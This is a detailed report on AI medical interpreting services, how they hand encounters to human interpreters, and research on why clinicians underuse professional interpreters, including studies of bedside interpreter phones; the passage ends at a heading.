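# Does Cheap AI Interpreting Reduce the Use of Human Interpreters and Other Expert Backup?

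## What is a human escalation path in an AI interpreting service?

A human escalation path is the route by which an AI service passes a case to a human expert. A service in which AI does the work first and a human expert can take over is a hybrid service. In medical interpreting, the spoken relay of a conversation between a clinician and a patient who do not share a language, several companies now sell AI software and promise that a person can take over when the software is not good enough. Hospitals have long paid trained people to interpret for patients with limited English proficiency, meaning those who do not speak English well enough for medical care. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well" (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LingualAI*).

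Suppose a nurse is using a tablet to interpret during a routine check of pulse, temperature and blood pressure with a patient who speaks only Spanish. Halfway through, the tablet translates something the patient says as "a little pain in the chest." The nurse can keep using the tablet to ask when the pain started, whether it spreads to the arm and whether it comes on with effort. Or the nurse can press a button, wait for a human interpreter and ask everything again. The tablet translates at once and has caused no problems so far. Equiti, a US company that supplies interpreters to hospitals, uses a similar example to explain its service. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a routine nursing check that reveals an acute risk, at which point the clinician can move the session to a live interpreter.

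### Professional and ad hoc interpreters

A professional interpreter is a trained and qualified person who interprets speech on site, by phone or by video. Their core job is to convey everything each speaker says in the other language and add nothing, but they can also ask what a speaker means and say when they are unsure of a word. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who uses an idiom for a tightness in the chest that comes and goes. The AI translates it literally as "discomfort" when "pressure" would have been better, and the clinician puts off further tests. A professional would have asked the patient what the phrase meant and conveyed its urgency.

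Hospitals reach professional interpreters in person, by phone, or by video. An on-site interpreter can see the patient's face but has to be free and in the building. A phone interpreter can only hear the patient but is usually reachable at any hour, and the large phone interpreting companies cover far more languages than a hospital could hire interpreters for. Video lets the interpreter and patient see each other, which makes remote sign language interpreting possible.

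The availability of professional interpreters varies a good deal. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026) describes Contra Costa Health, a Californian county system with 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Coverage is thinnest overnight. Staff report dropped calls and poor connections, and patients have arrived in the emergency room and in labour speaking languages that neither the system's own interpreters nor its fallback, the interpreting company LanguageLine, could cover.

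An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained stand-in, such as a relative or a bilingual receptionist. Clinicians also manage with no interpreter at all, using gestures and a few shared words. Residents, the doctors in training at US teaching hospitals, call managing without a professional interpreter "getting by". US civil rights rules require hospitals to give patients access to qualified interpreters, but the practice persists. So an AI service on a ward sometimes replaces a professional interpreter, sometimes replaces an ad hoc one, and sometimes is used where there would have been no interpreter.

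### From speech to speech

Translators work with written text and can correct a leaflet before any patient reads it. Interpreting, as Haynes points out, happens live and leaves no time for review. A mistake therefore reaches the other person within moments. A translation service can have a human check drafts at the end, but an interpreting service needs a way to bring a human in during the conversation.

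AI interpreters usually use a design called a cascading pipeline. BIG Language Solutions' *BIG’s Approach to Excellence in AI Interpretation* describes the steps in one commercial product. One component detects when the speaker has stopped talking. Speech recognition turns the sound into text in the speaker's language, machine translation turns that text into the listener's language, and a synthetic voice reads the result aloud. When the listener answers, the same steps run in the other direction. Some systems add a step. LingualAI, an application developed at the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, refines the clinical wording of the transcript before translating it.

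Errors can enter at every stage, and Singh and colleagues, who tested LingualAI, stress that early ones carry forward. If a monitor beeps over one word of the patient's remark about the chest and the recogniser writes down a different word, the translation model may translate the faulty Spanish sentence perfectly. The nurse hears only the final step, a synthetic voice that reads the wrong sentence in the same even tone as the right ones. The nurse also misses a catch of breath that the transcript left out.

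BIG trains its speech recogniser to ignore interruptions in the other language and continue with the current speaker's turn. This keeps the exchange orderly, but a patient who cries out while the nurse is still speaking could go uninterpreted, whereas a human interpreter on the line would hear the patient.

The most accurate models tend to be the slowest, so BIG uses smaller, faster ones in live calls and keeps large language models, the technology behind chatbots, out of the core of its pipeline. Haynes describes speech-to-speech systems that may use a large language model for the translation step.

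### The handoff

Each use of the escalation path is a handoff, and the handoff rate is the share of AI-handled encounters that pass to a human expert. On LanguageLine's automated interpreter, the user requests a handoff by pressing 0 or saying a phrase such as "I need a live interpreter". No Barrier, a start-up in San Francisco, puts a "human" button on the screen, according to its chief executive, Eyal Heldenberg, in *Medical Interpreting Where AI Makes Sense. Where it doesn't*.

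LanguageLine, Equiti and BIG all say that the button switches to a human interpreter without interrupting the conversation. Heldenberg writes in *Human Escalation* that on most platforms, as of December 2026, the AI session ends and the human joins with no history of the conversation, so the patient may have to repeat clinical information. He is also a seller, but his description is unflattering to his own trade, which is some reason to believe it. Both accounts can be true, because the line may stay open while the interpreter who joins knows nothing of what was said before. For the nurse, a handoff probably means waiting for a person, explaining the situation, and asking the patient about the chest pain again.

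An escalation path also needs human interpreters who can take the call. LanguageLine counts more than 25,000 interpreters of its own. Equiti, which announced its purchase of the AI company Lexi in October 2026, pairs Lexi's software with Martti, its existing human interpreting service. Start-ups that began with AI don't run large interpreter networks, Haynes notes, so they have to pass calls to another organisation's staff. Heldenberg wants hospitals to decide in advance which service receives the call and how fast it must answer, and warns against "a button that leads nowhere". The wait also depends on the language. In one of his illustrations, a phone line takes under a minute to find a Spanish interpreter and twelve to fifteen minutes to find a Haitian Creole one, for a twenty-minute consultation.

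### Who or what starts it

In the nurse's case, the clinician triggers the escalation. No Barrier builds its service around this trigger. Heldenberg writes that "The AI does not decide" and that the provider in the room is in charge. This is hard for a provider who speaks no Spanish, because they have to suspect an interpreting error from English that sounds fine. One check is back-translation, which means translating the output back into the original language to see whether the meaning was preserved. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss problems it doesn't flag, makes providers less likely to suspect an error.

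The patient can also ask for a human interpreter. BIG lets either party switch to one during a call, and Heldenberg says patient preference is the most common trigger in practice, though he gives no figures. Patients are well placed to notice when a question makes no sense in their own language. But they have to know that a human is available, and a patient who cannot reach or read the button must ask through the software that may be failing. Some patients will also ask for a human because AI is unfamiliar to them, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how often the AI makes mistakes.

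A third trigger, and the least settled, is software that detects a problem. LanguageLine announced that its escalation feature passes calls to a human automatically, but its product description says the system monitors the call and "prompts" escalation when it detects complexity or background noise. A prompt leaves the decision with a person who was about to carry on. BIG plans to add a prompt based on confidence monitoring. Heldenberg thinks a clinician should see a warning whenever the AI's confidence drops below a threshold, but he also reports that most platforms offer only manual switching. A program can measure noise and uncertain recognition, but a fluent wrong translation may leave no trace to measure, and Lopez Vera argues that translation models are not designed to detect when they are likely to fail.

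Finally, a rule can assign an encounter to a human before anyone speaks. Equiti's scheme, Modality Matters, sends approved lower-risk encounters to AI and reserves human interpreters for complex clinical decisions, cases where policy requires a human, and patients who request one. LanguageLine's *AI Interpreting Understanding the Complexity Spectrum* rates booking appointments as low in complexity, explaining insurance benefits as medium, and emergency medical response or a mental health crisis as high. Heldenberg would assign end-of-life conversations and consent for high-risk procedures to humans. Encounters assigned to a human this way never reach the AI, so they are strictly direct calls to a professional and are not counted in the handoff rate. A hospital can enforce its rule by building it into the record software as a hard stop, a step that the user must complete before going on.

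Rules of this kind sort encounters by what people expect them to be about. A check of vital signs looks routine until the patient mentions their chest. In an example from LanguageLine, a Spanish-speaking caller says his father has eaten little today and seems a bit tired. The AI translates the words correctly, but a human interpreter might notice a tone suggesting that the father is confused or barely responsive, and convey enough of it for the clinician to ask another question. Once a conversation changes like this, the advance rule no longer helps, and one of the other triggers has to bring in an interpreter. Hospitals must also write much of the rule themselves because, as the civil rights lawyer Deeana Jang told Haynes, federal rules do not clearly define a "critical" conversation.

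Opalite Health, a start-up launched in 2025, sorts conversations by risk and automatically flags some for human review. Haynes describes three tiers: low risk for routine reminders and educational content, medium for non-urgent clinical discussions, and high for complex or sensitive ones. The system flags the upper two for review by either the hospital's staff or certified interpreters working through an oversight portal, and staff can correct the output as it appears. Because the AI keeps interpreting during the review, this is closer to supervision than to a handoff, and it depends on a human actually watching.

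### The services on sale in 2026

Nearly all of these product details come from the sellers, some relayed by Pennic and Haynes. They are good evidence of what a company offers, but not of how its service runs on a busy ward.

Companies disagree about which conversations should start with AI. LanguageLine, which still invites customers to join a pilot, aims its automated interpreter at scheduling and basic questions and recommends human interpreters for high-stakes medical conversations. GLOBO (2025) made its AI interpreter, KAI, available at 3,000 US provider sites and reported that it worked particularly well in non-clinical, administrative settings. No Barrier's *AI Interpreting for Healthcare* offers "AI by default and human on demand" for both routine and complex encounters. Haynes found No Barrier at more than 150 sites early in 2026, and by December the company reported more than 300.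 Opalite Health says patients and providers in more than ten states use its product daily, and Haynes reports that its customers already use it for clinical discussions.

| Service | Languages offered with AI | Human backup | How a human comes in | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiti (Lexi with Martti) | More than 35 | Martti, in more than 250 languages | Advance rule, clinician's decision or patient's request | Pennic |
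| LanguageLine Automated Interpreter | 10 | More than 25,000 interpreters | User presses 0 or says a phrase; software may prompt or escalate | LanguageLine |
| No Barrier | 295 or more "language access options" | Interpreters on demand in the same platform | Clinician or patient asks | No Barrier |
| Opalite | More than 150 | Hospital staff or certified interpreters | Risk tier flags content for review | Haynes |
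| BIG Real-Time AI Interpreter | More than 15 | BIG's live interpreters | Either party switches; software prompt planned | BIG Language Solutions |

No Barrier's 295 "options" may include languages that only human interpreters handle. Heldenberg himself writes that when a vendor advertises more than 200 languages, AI usually handles some of them and human interpreters handle the rest by phone. An encounter in one of the phone languages starts with a human, so counting it as a handoff would overstate how often the AI escalates to one.

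The escalation path matters more when AI interprets from the start of every encounter, because almost every use of a professional interpreter then depends on someone deciding to interrupt a conversation already under way. If AI is used only at the front desk, a doctor who wants a professional interpreter calls one as before.

### When less human interpreting is a loss

Displacement means using AI in encounters that a professional would otherwise have handled, rather than in those that would have had an ad hoc interpreter or none. Erosion, a narrower term, means fewer handoffs or direct calls to professionals in encounters where a professional would have improved the result.

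For example, suppose 100 patients at a clinic need interpreting each week. Before AI, 40 get a professional and 60 get a relative, a bilingual clerk or nobody. After AI, 20 start with a professional, 75 start with the AI and 5 still rely on a relative. The AI hands 5 of its 75 to a human professional, a handoff rate of about 7%. Professionals now take part in 25 encounters, down from 40, and the AI handles 70 alone. If everyone who now gets a professional would also have had one before, the AI displaced a professional in 15 of those 70 encounters, and the other 55 would previously have had an ad hoc interpreter or none.

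Suppose that 12 of the 15 were blood pressure readings and changes of address, which the AI interpreted well enough, and 3 were conversations like the one about the chest. Erosion is then 3. Use of professionals fell by more than a third, but most of that fall did the patients no harm. Some of the other 55 may also have needed a professional, but they don't count as erosion because they did not have one before the AI came.

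Whether a professional "would have improved the result" depends on how long it takes to reach one as well as on the professional's skill. An interpreter who joins for the last five minutes of a twenty-minute consultation may help less than an imperfect machine that was there from the start. The same conversation could therefore count as erosion in Spanish at noon, when an interpreter may be available quickly, but not in Haitian Creole at three in the morning, when the wait may be long.

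The handoff rate alone is not enough to tell whether the use of human backup has eroded. A clinic could see a rate of 7% because the AI was good enough for nearly everything it was given, because an advance rule had already sent the hard cases to people, or because staff had stopped pressing the button. Heldenberg recommends a log of every encounter that records who interpreted, how confident the AI was and whether anyone escalated. That log would supply the rate, but to count erosion, someone who speaks both languages would have to review the encounters that stayed with the AI and judge which of them needed a person.

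## Why do clinicians skip professional interpreters who are available?

Clinicians go without a professional interpreter in an estimated 31% to 88% of encounters with patients who use another language for medical care. *Strategies to Increase Professional Interpreting in Clinical Settings* (Gutman, Rojas and colleagues, 2025) takes this range from eight publications that appeared between 2007 and 2021, before the AI services now on sale. The figures come from different hospitals and patients and were counted in different ways, so the range is not a margin of error around one national rate.

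In a 2023 survey of paediatric hospitalists, who treat children admitted to hospital, 65% said they always used an interpreter at admission, 57% at discharge and 40% on rounds, the team's visits to review each patient's care. These are shares of doctors, so they are hard to compare with shares of encounters. For example, a doctor who uses an interpreter for nine out of ten admissions is not counted in the 65%.

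### What the rates count

K. Casey Lion and colleagues filmed the paediatric emergency department visits of 50 Spanish-speaking families in a trial that assigned them to phone or video interpreting. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 86% of the phone group and 95% of the video group had a professional interpreter at least once during the visit. Physician's Weekly's *Language Interpreters Not Always a Go-To During Pediatric ED Visits* reports that staff used a professional in 36% of the 312 separate exchanges within those visits. The rate was 89% for detailed histories, 11% for procedures and 8% for giving medicines. Staff therefore went without a professional in 5% of video visits and 14% of phone visits but 64% of exchanges, because one interpreted exchange was enough to count the whole visit.

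Gutman and colleagues reviewed 39 attempts to raise the use of professionals, and the rates from before those attempts began vary just as much.

| Setting | What the study counted | Rate before the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric emergency department, Philadelphia | Visits with at least one professional, from interpreting records | 77% |
| Paediatric emergency department, Switzerland | The same | 11% |
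| Paediatric emergency department, US | Patients who said they always had a professional | 54% |
| The same US department | Visits where the clinician's notes mention one | 20% |
| Emergency department, US | Patients who had asked for an interpreter and whose notes mention one | 15.5% |
| Inpatient unit, US | Chinese- or Spanish-speaking patients who said they had one when consenting to surgery | 29.8% |

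The 54% and the 20% come from the same department but seem inconsistent. The 54% is the share of surveyed patients who said they always had a professional interpreter, while the 20% is the share recorded as having one at least once. Anyone who always had an interpreter also had one at least once, so the 54% should be the smaller figure. Clinicians may have used interpreters without recording it. The half of patients who answered the survey may also have had interpreters more often than the rest, or overestimated how often they had one. Gutman and colleagues point out that interpreting records have a different weakness, because they list only the calls that took place and not the conversations that went ahead without an interpreter.

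Differences in method are less likely to explain the gap between Philadelphia and Switzerland, because both studies matched interpreting records to visits. Some hospitals do seem to use professional interpreters several times as often as others.

Surveys of doctors give figures in the middle of the range. Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care*, analysed answers from 230 US primary care doctors who had patients with limited English proficiency. Of these doctors, 50.4% always or often used some kind of professional interpreter and 53.0% used some kind of ad hoc interpreter that often, so at least a few did both. The 50.4% may be too high, because only 35.5% of eligible doctors answered the survey and doctors know that using professionals is the more respectable answer. Quigley, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Concordance and Interpreter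 Use for Spanish-Preferring Patients*, put the share of outpatient providers who regularly use professionals at under a third.

Some encounters without a professional interpreter are no cause for concern because the doctor speaks the patient's language. In the same survey, 91 of the 230 doctors spoke with patients in a language other than English. Of those, 48 rated their skills in the language as excellent, but 22 rated them as fair or poor.

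### Getting by at two well-supplied hospitals

A shortage of interpreters explains part of the gap, as with the overnight cover at Contra Costa. *Getting By* (Diamond, Schenker and colleagues, 2008) largely ruled out shortage by studying two urban teaching hospitals with excellent interpreter services. According to UCSF's *Study explores underuse of interpreters in hospitals* (2009), one was in the eastern United States and one in the west, and interpreters for up to 170 languages were readily available on site or by phone. The researchers interviewed 20 internal medicine residents in depth.

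Each interview started with the resident's last rotation at the hospital. The interviewer asked about a time when the resident had used an interpreter, then about a time when they had not. Asking about a particular patient makes it harder for a resident to answer by reciting hospital policy. Follow-up questions covered the clinical task, who came to help, whether the resident ever regretted the choice, and whether they told anyone they had gone without an interpreter. Later questions covered errors, near misses, and what would make interpreters easier to use.

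Four themes recurred. The residents knew that they underused professional interpreters. They weighed how much a conversation would add to a clinical decision against the time it would take, and UCSF adds that they tended to reserve waiting for an interpreter for particularly complex decisions. If a relative was at the bedside or the resident knew some of the language, the resident might not consider calling an interpreter. The residents had come to treat these practices as normal, although they recognised that patients who needed interpreters were not getting equal care.

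Of these reasons, the hardest to change is probably that some clinicians never consider calling an interpreter. A shorter wait may lead to more calls from residents who weigh whether a conversation justifies the wait, but not from those who turn straight to the patient's daughter without making that comparison.

When doctors weigh whether to use an interpreter, they judge a conversation by what they need to know to make a decision. This overlooks patients' need to hear things that won't affect the decision. A doctor in a later Australian study said that patients who need interpreters often have blood tests or antibiotics "and they have no idea why".

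Twenty interviews can show that clinicians have a particular reason for skipping interpreters, but not how often they skip them for that reason. The interviewees were also doctors in training, in one specialty, at hospitals with unusually good interpreter services. Shortage is presumably a more common reason at a rural clinic with one phone line.

### Reasons that clinicians defend

For *Not Just "Getting By"*, Hsieh (2015) interviewed 39 professionals from nursing, mental health, emergency medicine, oncology, and obstetrics and gynaecology, in focus groups and individually. They too worked at a large academic centre with a reputation for excellent interpreter services, but they were less apologetic about skipping interpreters. They again cited lack of time, and not only because of long waits. They worried about disrupting the rest of the day's schedule and adding to colleagues' workloads,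 and some patients' conditions were too urgent to wait. They also found it hard to build a relationship with a patient through a third person, and some lacked confidence that interpreters understood the clinical complexities.

Hsieh concluded that providers make calculated decisions about when to use interpreters, but the residents Diamond and colleagues interviewed sounded more like they were describing a lapse. The difference matters because a lapse calls for a reminder, whereas clinicians who skip interpreters deliberately need a better interpreting service. Interviews can't fully settle which explanation is closer to the truth, because people who skip a step they believe in can usually give a reason afterwards.

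In *What Weighs into a Clinician's Decision to Request an Interpreter?*, Molina, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran a discrete choice experiment with 93 clinicians at a large urban academic centre. The clinicians read descriptions of imaginary encounters that differed in seven features, and a statistical model estimated from their choices how much each feature mattered. Whether the patient's English seemed good enough for the encounter carried 27.1% of the total weight, the clinical complexity of the encounter 19.4%, and the presence of a bilingual relative 18.8%. These shares depend on how the researchers described each feature, and the clinicians were not in a hurry as they would be on a ward, so the ranking of the features is more informative than the exact percentages.

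### Convenience and time pressure

The reasons fall into five groups: convenience, time pressure, cost, habit and norms, and sound clinical judgement. Convenience is easiest to see when staff have already booked an interpreter. For *What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems?*, White, Plompen and colleagues (2019) spoke to 11 professional interpreters at two Melbourne hospitals. The interpreters said that if a patient's daughter arrived before they did, staff would use her rather than wait. Some clinicians carried on through the family even with the interpreter in the room. Since the interpreter was already booked, neither a shortage nor the trouble of booking can explain these choices.

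The interpreters had a professional interest in saying this, but clinicians at the same two hospitals had already said much the same. White, Plompen and colleagues (2018) held focus groups with 32 clinicians and checked the records of 100 patients for *The experience of interpreter access and language discordant clinical encounters*. All 100 patients had used the interpreting service at least once, but relatives had interpreted for at least 49 of them during the same stay. Doctors spoke of "taking the path of least resistance" and complained that the booking software was clunky. One said the easiest thing was to look around the team for a colleague who spoke the language.

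Time pressure works differently because it can lead a doctor to skip the conversation altogether. Doctors in the Melbourne focus groups said they ordered more tests and treated the results rather than wait for an interpreter, because filling in a request form was quicker. They did not use interpreters on morning ward rounds, partly because the diagnostic departments seemed to shut down after 2 p.m. and orders had to go in early. A junior doctor usually had to find an interpreter for later in the day.

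A wait also adds proportionally more time to a short conversation. If it takes three minutes to reach an interpreter, a twenty-minute history becomes 15% longer, while a two-minute explanation of a tablet takes two and a half times as long. This may help explain the 8% for giving medicines in the filmed visits, and it fits what patients say about nurses, who often talk with them only briefly. In *Patterns of Interpreter Use for Hospitalized Patients with Limited English Proficiency*, Schenker, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2011) asked 234 Spanish- and Chinese-speaking patients about their hospital stays. An interpreter of any kind had been present with the doctor at admission for 57% of patients, but with nurses for only 37%. Professional interpreters were rare in both cases. With nurses, patients often managed without an interpreter or barely spoke at all.

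### Cost, when the interpreter is free

In the United States, an interpreter costs roughly $1.25 to $3 a minute by phone and $45 to $150 an hour in person, and most states' public insurance programmes do not reimburse the cost. Hospital clinicians rarely pay for the interpreters they call, but owners of small practices do. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 28.4% of doctors in private practice regularly used professional interpreters, compared with 67.6% in large medical groups. Price is one likely cause of the gap, though large groups also have staff to arrange the calls.

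Australian general practitioners can use the government's Translating and Interpreting Service for free, by phone or in person. In *Response to language barriers with patients from refugee background in general practice*, Saito, Harris and colleagues (2021) surveyed 55 of these doctors in 31 practices at the start of OPTIMISE, a trial of support for practices with refugee patients. All but one of the practices had registered with the service, but the doctors reported using it with only 21% of their refugee patients who had limited English.

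Fifty-three of the 55 doctors named at least one barrier. The most common was the availability of interpreters, chosen by 44% of one trial group and 53% of the other, followed by time and cost. Yet when researchers interviewed people at these practices, availability hardly came up except for certain languages and dialects and for calls after hours. Some doctors who ticked "availability" may have meant that nobody was available at that moment. The interviewees talked more about the extra minutes, which the standard consultation fee does not cover. Even when the interpreter is free, a general practitioner loses the fee from another patient who could have been seen in that time.

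Some Canadian clinicians also rarely use the interpreters available to them. *Medical Interpreting Services for Refugees in Canada* reports that family doctors in British Columbia have had publicly funded interpreting since 2017 but use it in fewer than 10% of the cases where it would be appropriate. It also reports that an emergency department in Kingston, Ontario, used its phone service for under 1% of patients with language barriers between 2012 and 2021. A lower price alone evidently does little to increase use among doctors who weren't paying for interpreting in the first place.

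### Habit and norms

Doctors who have practised longer use professional interpreters less. Among the primary care doctors Chen and colleagues surveyed, 85.7% of those with ten years in practice or fewer used them regularly, compared with 29.5% of those with more than thirty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice setting and other characteristics. Newer doctors may have had better training in working with interpreters, or doctors may become more likely to make do without them as the years pass. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

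Encouragement from their department probably also makes clinicians more likely to use professional interpreters. *Overcoming language barriers with foreign-language speaking patients*, a survey at a Swiss hospital, found that most staff preferred ad hoc interpreters. Staff in departments that actively encouraged professional interpreting were more likely to prefer professionals and to have used one, though the departments that encouraged it may have been those whose staff already liked interpreters.

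When nobody encourages clinicians to use interpreters, each tends to feel less responsible for doing so. Residents at two hospitals with readily available interpreters said their supervisors gave them little incentive to use them, and they tended to leave the task to others. One was comfortable with a more cursory examination because "someone is talking to [the patient] and getting a good history at some point". If every doctor on a ward reasons this way, nobody may take a proper history. None of the general practitioners in the OPTIMISE survey had been offered training in working with an interpreter, although they were the main users of the service.

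### Sound judgement and guesswork

Going without a professional interpreter is sometimes a good decision. Alicia Fernandez, senior author of *Getting By*, told UCSF that calling an interpreter may not be necessary in some situations. A doctor who speaks fluent Arabic doesn't need an interpreter for an Arabic-speaking patient, and 71% of the OPTIMISE practices had at least one doctor who spoke a language of recently arrived refugees. A relative can also tell a doctor things an interpreter probably wouldn't know, such as whether the patient is usually this confused at home.

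Clinicians also make sensible distinctions between tasks. *The use of Spanish language skills by physicians and nurses* (Diamond, Tuot and Karliner, 2012) found that most clinicians with limited Spanish called a professional interpreter for difficult conversations and for consent to procedures. But they also used their own Spanish in important clinical situations. Nurses, 82% of whom spoke little Spanish, more often relied on themselves or an ad hoc interpreter for tasks that involved exchanging information. These tasks included giving medicines, where a misunderstanding can harm a patient as badly as one about consent.

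Patient preference is harder to assess. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of doctors said that patients who declined a professional or preferred a relative affected their care at least sometimes, and almost the same share (78.3%) blamed logistics. Some OPTIMISE doctors reported that patients feared for their confidentiality, a serious worry in a small refugee community where the interpreter may be a neighbour. The 12 patients White and colleagues interviewed in Melbourne described it differently. They wanted family involved in decisions but agreed that more access to interpreters would have helped. Few remembered being offered one, and several felt too guilty about their English to ask. A patient who arrives with her son may prefer his help, or she may expect that nobody else will be there to interpret.

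Whether the patient's English is good enough carried the most weight in the choice experiment, but it is also the least reliable of the judgements clinicians make. The interpreters in Melbourne said that staff often overestimate patients' English. One added that patients overestimate it too, because they can manage tasks like buying a newspaper. Neither side can easily notice the mistake, since a patient who misunderstands a question can still nod and smile.

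### With a machine interpreter in the room

None of these studies put an AI interpreter on the ward, so we have to infer its effects from the reasons clinicians gave for not using professional interpreters. An AI interpreter would weaken the reasons for using no interpreter at all. A nurse with the tablet in hand would have nothing to book and hardly any wait, and a doctor would have less reason to order a test instead of asking a question. A clinician's guess about the patient's English would matter less, because either of them could have an unclear phrase translated in seconds. Relatives would probably interpret less often too. These changes would help patients wherever the AI does better than gestures or an anxious relative.

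Most of the reasons for skipping a professional would get stronger if an AI interpreter were available on a tablet. The residents in Diamond and colleagues' study never got as far as deciding whether to call a professional when a relative was present, and a tablet would still be there at night after relatives had gone home. Clinicians who are short of time would also be less likely to call a professional once a conversation was running smoothly without one. The price of a call would begin to matter to whoever pays for both services, even if the clinician never sees the bill.

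AI interpreting could change norms in either direction. If hospitals come to expect interpreting in every conversation, a nurse who hands out medicines using only gestures will stand out, which would be an improvement. But the residents who got by without professional interpreters also had misgivings, which may have prompted some of the calls they did make. A doctor who has used an AI tool supplied by the hospital has much less reason to feel uneasy, and so may call an interpreter less often.

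A good AI interpreter would allow more encounters to go ahead safely without a professional. It might also suit patients who distrust interpreters from their own community, and clinicians who dislike having a third person in the room. But doubts about its accuracy could discourage clinicians from using it. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 30.0% of doctors said that concerns about the accuracy of professional interpreting affected their care at least sometimes, and doctors who worry about a trained person may well worry more about software. Still, half of the OPTIMISE doctors already used substitutes such as bilingual staff, relatives and online translation apps, though Saito and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the apps.

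How many professional interpreters AI displaces will depend heavily on the task. In the filmed emergency visits, staff used a professional in 8% of exchanges about giving medicines and 89% of detailed histories, so AI could displace a professional in at most those shares of each. Sellers who start with routine encounters are therefore mostly entering situations where patients had an ad hoc interpreter or none. Professionals could lose much more work if nurses and doctors who get used to the AI for medicines start using it to take histories.

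## Does making the interpreter easier to reach raise use?

If clinicians skip interpreters because calling one takes time and trouble, use should rise when a hospital makes it easier. Gutman and colleagues reviewed 39 attempts to increase the use of professional interpreters. In 37 of them, hospitals reported an increase on at least one measure. Eighteen of the 39 made interpreters easier to reach, for example with a phone at every bed, more video devices, or an interpreter stationed on the ward at busy times. Others relied on teaching, new policies or changes to the record software, and most hospitals combined several approaches.

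The 37 successes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Nearly all the studies compared a hospital before and after a change, so other events in those months could have affected the figures. Only two were randomised trials, and neither tested easier access by itself. One compared different ways of asking patients about interpreters. The other was OPTIMISE, the Australian trial in practices with refugee patients, where the support varied from practice to practice. Interpreted consultations rose from 101 to 174 in the supported practices and from 42 to 45 in the rest, but these counts are not adjusted for how many patients needed an interpreter. Hospitals whose attempts failed are also less likely to have published their results.

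Gutman and colleagues rated seven studies as having a low risk of bias. Two of them report on the same project, so the seven studies cover six projects. These include both of the attempts that found no increase, a Spanish course for doctors and a programme in Bern. A third project, which installed bedside phones, counts as a success, but its increase was not statistically significant. So only three of the six found a clear increase, a much lower share than 37 out of 39.

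One of those three came about because of the pandemic, when a US paediatric emergency department encouraged staff to talk to families by phone instead of face to face. The share of visits with a professional interpreter rose from 59% to 73%, possibly because a doctor who is already on the phone can add an interpreter with little extra effort.

### A phone at every bed

In *Convenient Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Decreases Readmission Rates*, Karliner, Pérez-Stable and Gregorich (2017) studied what happened when a hospital put a dual-handset phone beside every patient with limited English proficiency on its medicine floor. The clinician and patient each had a receiver, and one button connected them to a professional interpreter at any hour, in more than 100 languages.

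Before that, the floor had at most five of these phones. Staff kept them on carts at the nursing station or in locked cabinets, and had to find one and wheel it to the room. Often the phones were already in use. The bedside phones arrived in July 2008, but a remodel eight months later took them away from the beds. The floor still had 32 to 44 phones, but they were harder to get to.

The table gives the average number of interpreter calls for each patient discharged.

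| Patient's language | Before | Phone at every bedside | After the remodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 1.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Spanish | 1.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Chinese | 2.1 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| Russian | 2.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Other | 1.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The briefings staff got when the phones were introduced may explain part of the rise. The fall is stronger evidence that ease of access affects use, because calls dropped by a quarter after the phones were moved for reasons unrelated to interpreting. Some of that drop may still be due to fading enthusiasm. In-person interpreting stayed below half an encounter per patient throughout, so the phone calls were not simply replacing visits from staff interpreters.

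Calls for Spanish-speaking patients fell by half after the remodel. Karliner and colleagues think that clinicians who spoke some Spanish used the phone when it was beside the bed and went back to relying on their own Spanish when it wasn't. That fits what nurses and doctors on the same floor had said in an earlier survey. It fits the "other" row less well, because calls also fell by over 40% for that group, which includes languages such as Vietnamese and Amharic that few of the staff are likely to have spoken.

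Even at the peak, staff did not call very often. Hospital stays averaged about five and a half days, so 7.9 calls is about three every two days from all the doctors and nurses combined. The billing records imply that the average call lasted roughly nine minutes in all three periods. That average would probably have dropped if staff had started calling every time they gave a pill or took a blood pressure reading, so many short exchanges presumably still happened without an interpreter.

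Readmissions within 30 days fell from 17.8% to 13.4% among these patients while the phones were at the bedside, then rose to 20.3% after the remodel. The whole benefit disappeared even though three-quarters of the calls continued, so chance may have played a part. Karliner and colleagues estimate that the phones prevented 119 readmissions, but the rates they report imply only about 16 among the 365 stays in that period. At $11,086 a stay, their figure, preventing even 16 would have saved about $177,000, compared with the $28,001 spent on calls.

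### Consent and discharge

Staff can call interpreters often on average and still not call when it matters most. Lee, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2017), in *Increased Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Improves Informed Consent*, studied one such moment, informed consent for invasive procedures. They interviewed Chinese- and Spanish-speaking patients having these procedures, 84 before a hospital put a dual-handset phone in every room and 68 afterwards. The phones reached an interpreter in under a minute.

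The share of patients who had a professional interpreter when they signed the consent form rose from 29.8% to 39.7%, but the study was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. The share with an ad hoc interpreter, nearly always a relative, barely moved from about a third; using a relative already at the bedside is still quicker than using a phone that connects in under a minute.

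The share of patients who said they understood the reasons and risks very well and had all their questions answered did rise, from 29% to 54%, compared with 74% of English speakers. Lee and colleagues suggest that patients had more chances to ask questions through the phone earlier in their stay. If so, counting interpreter use only at the signing understates how much the phones helped.

The phones made no visible difference at discharge. Gutman and colleagues report that 15% of patients had a professional interpreter for discharge teaching before the phones and 7% after, which is not a significant change either. In *Hospital discharge preparedness for patients with limited English proficiency* (2018), 43% of patients said family members still interpreted for them after the phones arrived, and 22% said they had no interpreter at all. Nurses and residents said they wanted an interpreter in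 the room for complicated discharges and talked directly to the family for routine ones.

A US children's hospital got better results by combining bedside phones with staff teaching and a pop-up recommendation to use the phone for brief conversations. The share of parents who said they always had a professional interpreter rose from 53.3% to 71.8%, and was still 69.3% the following year. The hospital had kept its phones, unlike the medicine floor. But more than four in ten parents still reported using ad hoc interpreters, down from just over half.

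### What clinicians said about the phones

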